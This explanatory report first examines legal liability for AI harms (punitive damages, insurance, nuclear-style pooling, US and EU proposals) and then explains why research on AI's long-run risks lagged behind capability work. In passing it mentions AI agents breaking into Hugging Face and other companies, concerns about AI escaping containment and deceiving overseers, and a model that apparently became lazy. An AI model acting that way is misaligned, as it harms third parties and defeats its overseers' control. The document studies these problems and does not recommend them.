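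### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, since a developer might be unable to pay for the harm afterwards. If a developer caused a smaller accident that showed it had risked a catastrophe, it would pay compensation for the accident plus punitive damages that reflected the catastrophe that might have happened.

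In the example above, the developer could never pay $9.5 trillion of the damage, which is an expected loss of $9.5 billion. Suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that the same fault shows up in a small accident. To make the developer bear the missing $9.5 billion on average, the punitive damages would have to be

$9.5 billion / (1/20) = $190 billion

If the $1 billion precaution also halved the chance of the small accident, it would now save the developer $4.75 billion in expected punitive damages plus the original $0.25 billion, for a total of $5 billion, which equals the gain to society.

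The example assumes numbers that no court has. The right award would be $19 billion if the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, but $1.9 trillion, more than the developer could pay, if it were 1 in 100. Expert estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Xinhua reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to five customer datasets, so compensation for that attack might be small, which would also limit the punitive damages. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, a requirement that Weil would ask legislatures to drop.

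A company might also try to hide a near miss that could lead to a $190 billion award against it, so Weil's scheme needs strict duties to report incidents. The scheme also depends on near misses happening, because a fault that first appears in a catastrophe would never lead to an award.

### Insurance, pooling and rules in advance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, as most countries require drivers to. Insurers would charge less to developers that took precautions, so even a developer with few assets would have a reason to take them. In the example, the fair premium for $2 trillion of cover would be $2 billion. The precaution would cut that to $1 billion, and so pay for itself. But no insurer could pay out $2 trillion, and insurers have little data from which to price such a risk. Compulsory insurance is more useful for accidents costing millions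 or a few billion dollars, particularly when a small company causes them.

Nuclear liability law offers a model for larger accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, an American law passed in 1957, requires each operator to carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies in a similar pool might press a careless rival to improve, which would counter the incentive to cut corners as they race each other.

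The nuclear model's cap on liability weakens the incentive to reduce risk. If each AI developer's share were capped at $50 billion, halving the risk in the example would save a developer only $25 million, a tenth of what it would save under ordinary liability. The nuclear model is therefore better at compensating victims than at preventing accidents. Prevention in the nuclear industry depends mostly on a regulator that can refuse a licence.

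Regulation before harm occurs doesn't depend on what the developer owns. A regulator that knew of the $1 billion precaution could order it. But developers usually know more than regulators about which precautions would work, and a company that only has to obey rules has no reason to look for better precautions. Liability gives it that reason when it can afford to pay for the harm. When it can't, prevention has to depend mainly on rules made in advance, perhaps backed by criminal penalties for reckless executives, since a prison sentence deters people whatever their company is worth.

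### Proposed and existing law

The most ambitious American proposal is the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody chose the victim. The sponsors also want civil penalties for companies that break the rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer held liable for a catastrophe might still be unable to pay for it.

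Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal is law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

The European Union is further ahead for ordinary products. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and that its maker is liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. These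 presumptions remove much of the maker's advantage in a dispute over how an AI system works.

The family of the hospital patient could claim under the directive, but Hugging Face could not, even if the attack had happened in Europe next year, because only individuals can claim and an unreleased research model is not on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people and businesses who had to prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The break-ins of 2026 have revived the debate, including over harm done during testing. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps in the law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe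 Ready for Advanced AI?*

### The case against wider liability

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause could stop them from offering products that do more good than harm. Suppose a medical AI system gives patients $100 million worth of better health and causes $20 million worth of injuries, while its developer earns $10 million. A developer that had to pay for every injury would lose $10 million and withdraw the system, even though patients are far better off with it. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when lawsuits helped to drive several American companies out of making vaccines. Congress responded with a fund that compensates injured people from a small tax on each dose.

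This is a good argument for leniency toward useful products, but it is much weaker when the victims don't use the product. Patients receive the benefits of a medical system along with its risks, whereas Hugging Face received nothing from OpenAI's test and had no chance to refuse it. Limiting the strictest rules to third-party harm, as the SAFE AI Act draft seems to, would answer much of the objection.

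Liability may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and absorb large losses. Anthropic could pay a $2 billion insurance premium without much difficulty, but a start-up couldn't pay it at all. Liability would be particularly hard on developers who publish their models' weights, because they can't monitor how others use the weights or recall them. But existing law already favours small companies in another way. A company with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million, however much damage it risks, so it has even less reason than a large company to take expensive precautions. Insurance requirements based on how dangerous a model's abilities are, rather than on the size of its developer, would not burden most start-ups. They would still prevent a small company from building something very dangerous, which is arguably their purpose.

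### Whether the machine could be the defendant

Some legal scholars think advanced AI systems should eventually become legal persons. Alexander and colleagues distinguish companies, which the law creates as persons to organise the rights and duties of the people involved, from human beings, whose personhood the law only recognises. They argue that treating every AI system as an object could eventually make the law contradict itself, for example when people try to leave an inheritance to a robot companion.

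Legal personhood for AI agents would do little for the people they harm. A victim could sue the agent but collect only what it owned, and its developer could make sure it owned very little. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each agent to carry enough insurance to cover the harm, but they could require the same of its developer without making the agent a person.

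## Why the long-run consequences were studied less than capabilities

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system causes costly damage that nobody foresaw, a question similar to the one now at issue in California's case against OpenAI. The panel doubted that people would lose control of such systems on a large scale. Its report is a good record of how the field's leaders thought about long-run consequences before modern AI, and it helps explain why so few of them were studying those consequences.

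### The Asilomar panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up the panel in 2008 under Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, a developer of Google's driverless car. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organisers chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

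The chairs thought AI researchers and the biologists were alike only in their sense of responsibility. The biologists had just learned to modify genes and had recently paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing. The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these concerns suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

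The panel did not dismiss the subject entirely. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. In his slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that the panel's general view favoured careful study without much urgency.

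The panel was more willing to prepare for other threats. Its members knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI to make malicious software more effective, but they recommended research on defences without waiting for one. They could have applied the same reasoning to loss of control, but they may have seen a difference because malicious software already existed, while no machine in 2009 could have escaped human control.

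### Russell's explanations

Stuart Russell was more worried. In 2013 he organised a panel at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, on what would happen if the field succeeded. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he called success the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last".

Stuart Russell discussed the neglect of human-level AI's long-run consequences with GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities and was investigating the risks of AI. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), earlier workshops on human-level AI had dealt with whether it was feasible, not with how good or bad its effects might be. Russell had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

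Russell gave several reasons for this neglect:

- The subject seemed unserious, because it belonged to science fiction and to a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials.
- AI experts sometimes took warnings as attacks on their field by people who feared technology.
- Work on distant risks took time away from current projects.
- No international organisation set guidelines for the whole field.
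- Researchers had no technical framework in which to study the risks rigorously.

Russell considered the missing framework the main obstacle. He also said that a company or researcher could gain billions of dollars by slightly improving an algorithm, which suggests an economic explanation as well. These are one person's impressions, and GiveWell's notes summarize them rather than transcribe them. But Russell gave them before the field began to change, so later events are a fair test of them.

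### How the share has changed

In 2014 the field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives budgets of about $1 million a year for the Future of Humanity Institute and about $1.2 million for MIRI, two of the few organisations that worked on the subject. Systematic counts of research came later and differ in what they include.

| What the measure covers | Safety's share | What counts as safety |
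|---|---|---|
| Papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2019 | 0.3% | Safety of advanced AI, without fairness or general reliability |
| The same conferences, 2022 | 1.0% | As above |
| The same conferences, 2024 | 4.2% | As above |
| The same conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | As above |
| AI articles worldwide, data to 2023 | about 2% | Almost anything linked to safety or security |
| Staff at four AI companies, 2026 | 3.4% | Full-time safety jobs |

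The conference figures come from a language model that sorted 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract. It classified 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers, and 999 of the 11,979 from 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The boundaries of the category are fuzzy, but the 25-fold rise in the share of safety papers is too large to be just an artefact of classification.

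The worldwide figure is from *Still a drop in the bucket*, a report by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University. ETO found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number more than quadrupled over that period, but safety's share stayed small because the rest of AI research grew too. ETO's definition of safety also includes topics such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias, according to an earlier report in the series, *The state of global AI safety research*, so research on the long-run dangers of human-level machines must have been well below 2% of the total.

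The staff figure is a newspaper columnist's rough estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that about 373 of more than 11,000 employees focused on making AI safe, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Organisations dedicated to AI safety employed perhaps 1,100 people in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, though that count overlaps with Olson's and misses many academics.

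The gap is largest in funding. The main philanthropic funders gave very roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025, about 0.2% of US private investment in AI that year, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. The comparison leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety, and private investment pays for much besides research. But the gap would still be wide if total spending on safety were ten times the philanthropic figure.

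### Ridicule and defensiveness

If the subject was neglected because it seemed unserious, research should have grown once eminent people endorsed it. They did so less than a year after Russell's interview. On 11 January 2015, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced that more than 70 researchers had called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute's letter, formally titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), eventually had more than 11,000 signatures. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, all three founders of DeepMind, and eight members of the Asilomar panel, including both chairs.

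Yet four years later, safety papers still made up only 0.3% of papers at the three conferences. One reason may be that the letter committed its signatories to little. Its text doesn't mention human-level machines or loss of control, which appear only in an attached document on research priorities. GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories meant to endorse work on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It reasoned that if they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which would itself be concerning.

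Selman explained the change in opinion differently in his slides. He wrote that about five years after the Asilomar meeting, a good fraction of AI researchers had begun to see progress as accelerating dramatically. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Robots and other systems could now "see" and "hear", so researchers could apply decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. If he was right, laboratory results did more than philosophers' arguments to make the subject respectable.

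Public attention followed a similar course. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, but they had drawn far less attention. The warnings had changed much less than the circumstances: by 2026, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and AI agents had broken into real companies.

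The defensiveness that Russell described has also become harder to sustain, because many warnings now come from inside the field. Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical panel, and Sheila McIlraith, another member, both co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility.

This doesn't prove that the panel was careless. Some members had asked for this kind of analysis, and most of the evidence in the 2026 paper, such as the share of code that AI writes, did not exist in 2009. The two panellists who co-wrote the paper can't speak for the other 23, but their involvement shows that respected researchers can now take up the subject in public without obvious damage to their standing.

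### Questions without methods

Russell had a plan for creating the missing framework. About a dozen researchers would go on a retreat for a week or two, spend a few years publishing a framework and some useful results, and then apply to government agencies for money.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, records that the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, and that Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on 15 January. The institute then received more than 300 grant applications, for nearly $100 million in total. The response suggests that a shortage of funds had been holding some researchers back, although some may have adapted existing projects to suit the new money.

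They also had an agenda. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the institute compiled for potential applicants, covered computer science, economics, law and ethics. It divided the technical work into four problems:

| Problem | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorised access? |
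| Control | If I built the system wrong, can I fix it? |

The economic questions included how people might flourish without needing to work, with aristocrats and the citizens of Qatar as possible models.

Safety's share did not rise soon after 2015, as it should have if researchers had lacked only an agenda. This counts against a simple version of Russell's explanation. But an agenda can list questions without providing a framework for answering them. Engineers can verify ordinary software because they know exactly what machine it will run on, whereas an AI system must act in surroundings its designers only partly understand. According to the survey, existing mathematical guarantees for learning systems needed impractically large amounts of data and usually rested on unrealistic assumptions.

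Workable methods came later, when researchers could experiment on capable language models. Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences have accepted since 2019 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers), or training models to behave as intended (457). Safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous.

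That timing supports Russell's explanation if "framework" means having something to experiment on. But it fits other explanations equally well, because ChatGPT also brought public attention, new funding and a commercial need for models that behaved acceptably.

Economists already had a framework they could have applied to human-level machines much earlier, and some did. Tadepalli, for example, adapts an existing growth model to AI research by replacing capital with compute. But Korinek and Suh published their model in 2024, Restrepo in 2025, and Jones and Tonetti in 2026. This suggests that many economists were waiting for signs that such machines might be close, rather than for better models, though a handful of papers can't establish how the whole profession behaved. AI companies also now seek economists' help, and Korinek lists Anthropic as one of his affiliations.

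The lack of a central organisation explains much less, because capability research flourished without one. Governments and companies have since produced several shared agendas. Singapore held a second international meeting on safety research in May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The meeting's organisers hoped to attract enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such bodies can tell researchers which problems matter most, but the research still needs funding.

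### What a developer gains from each kind of research

A company can sell a more capable model and keep much of the gain. If it makes a catastrophe less likely, most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay for it. A company that cares only about money will carry out a research project when

k × B > c

where B is the project's total benefit to society, k is the fraction the company keeps and c is the cost.

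Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can spend $100 million on either of two projects. The capability project would create $1 billion of value, of which the developer would keep $300 million. The safety project would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is also worth $1 billion to society. But the developer can't lose more than its own $500 billion, so the safety project is worth only $50 million to the developer.

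| | Capability project | Safety project |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Fraction the developer keeps | 30% | 5% |
| Developer's gain | $300 million | $50 million |
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Developer's profit or loss | +$200 million | −$50 million |

The developer would choose the capability project, though both are equally valuable to society. Competition among companies strengthens this preference. Developers do have good reason to fix faults that could lose them customers, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. The theory therefore predicts that companies will invest in making products reliable for customers and neglect dangers to everyone else.

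If incentives caused the imbalance, safety's share of staff and money should have stayed low, and it has. Epoch AI found that over about a year the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These openings show where the companies expect to grow, but they don't measure current staff, and hiring more salespeople doesn't have to come at the expense of safety staff. Anthropic, founded by people who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, is now a public company worth about $1 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

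The rise in conference papers is harder to reconcile with the economic explanation, but academics need publications and citations more than sales. Working on safety, at least under ETO's broad definition, did not mean getting fewer citations. ETO found that the average safety-related article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

Author affiliations also fit this account. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026 only about 16% did, though the search probably missed some links. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the specialist organisations, who presumably now find the subject interesting, publishable or good for their careers.

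A combination of causes fits the evidence better than any single cause. Ridicule and a lack of methods kept researchers away from studying long-run consequences while capable machines seemed distant. As those obstacles weakened, academic work on safety grew quickly, but companies kept putting most of their people and money into capabilities.

### The case for waiting

Neglecting the subject may have been partly reasonable. GiveWell pointed out in 2015 that the largest risks were probably decades away. Later researchers would understand the danger better, so their work might make earlier efforts redundant. Early work might also address the wrong technology, as someone writing aircraft safety rules in 1850 would probably have spent a lot of time on balloons.

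Some of the 2015 survey's technical proposals assumed that engineers would assemble AI systems from separate parts, such as a model of the world and a statement of goals, and could then check each part. Companies instead built large neural networks whose parts nobody designed individually. But the survey also covered how to contain software that tries to escape, how to set tripwires that reveal misbehaviour, and how to detect an intention to deceive. OpenAI and Anthropic faced versions of all three problems in 2026.

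Early research was also cheap. The two institutes for which GiveWell gave figures together cost a little over $2 million a year, so even if nine-tenths of their work had proved useless, society would have lost very little. GiveWell also argued that research should start early because a mature field takes years to build. Many experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, so nobody could safely assume there was plenty of time.

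This reply best supports small amounts of exploratory work. It would not have justified moving half of all AI researchers to safety research in 2009, when they had no systems to test their ideas on.

Early work also neglected some risks. GiveWell observed that organisations such as MIRI had concentrated on machines escaping control and had given much less attention to governments using AI for war or social control. Amodei, then a scientific adviser to GiveWell, suggested that the effects on military strategy might be among the most serious and least studied risks. More research on the same few questions would not have helped much with those risks.

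### Distant risks and present harms

A different objection is that talk of distant catastrophes draws attention away from people AI is harming now. The Asilomar panel complained in 2009 that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more immediate opportunities and problems. A legislator who spends a hearing on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software or invasions of privacy.

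Long-run consequences and present harms compete less for research, because both have received little of it compared with capabilities. ETO's figure of about 2% covers fairness and security as well as loss of control. Moving all the money for long-run research to present harms would have barely changed the balance with capability work. Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most advanced models still rarely publish results on responsible AI tests, such as those for fairness and privacy. Long-run worries can hardly be the main cause of that, since the developers publish plenty of results on capability.

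Some work addresses both present harms and long-run risks. Methods for explaining a model's decisions can expose discrimination in current systems and hidden aims in future ones, and research on surveillance or unemployment is useful whether or not machines reach human level. But the overlap is incomplete. A theory of how to control a superintelligence won't help somebody who has lost a job because of faulty software and needs a remedy now.

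### Where safety work ends

The measures all depend on telling safety research from capability research, which is often difficult. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Leaving out every paper on this kind of training would reduce safety's share of conference papers since 2019 from 4.2% to about 3.4%. Some interpretability research may also help companies build more capable models, so the share of work that improves only safety could be lower still.

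Stanford HAI notes that making a model safer can reduce its accuracy, which gives a company a commercial reason to limit its safety work. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with the exercises that seemed to make Mythos 5 lazy.

Companies' publications are a poor guide to how they divide their effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify, by title, 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. But the method counts a short blog post the same as a year's research, and Anthropic's share could have fallen just because its product teams started publishing more.

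Compute would be a better measure because it is expensive and companies record how they use it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anyone using such figures would still have to decide whether a training run that made a model both safer and more useful counted as safety research.
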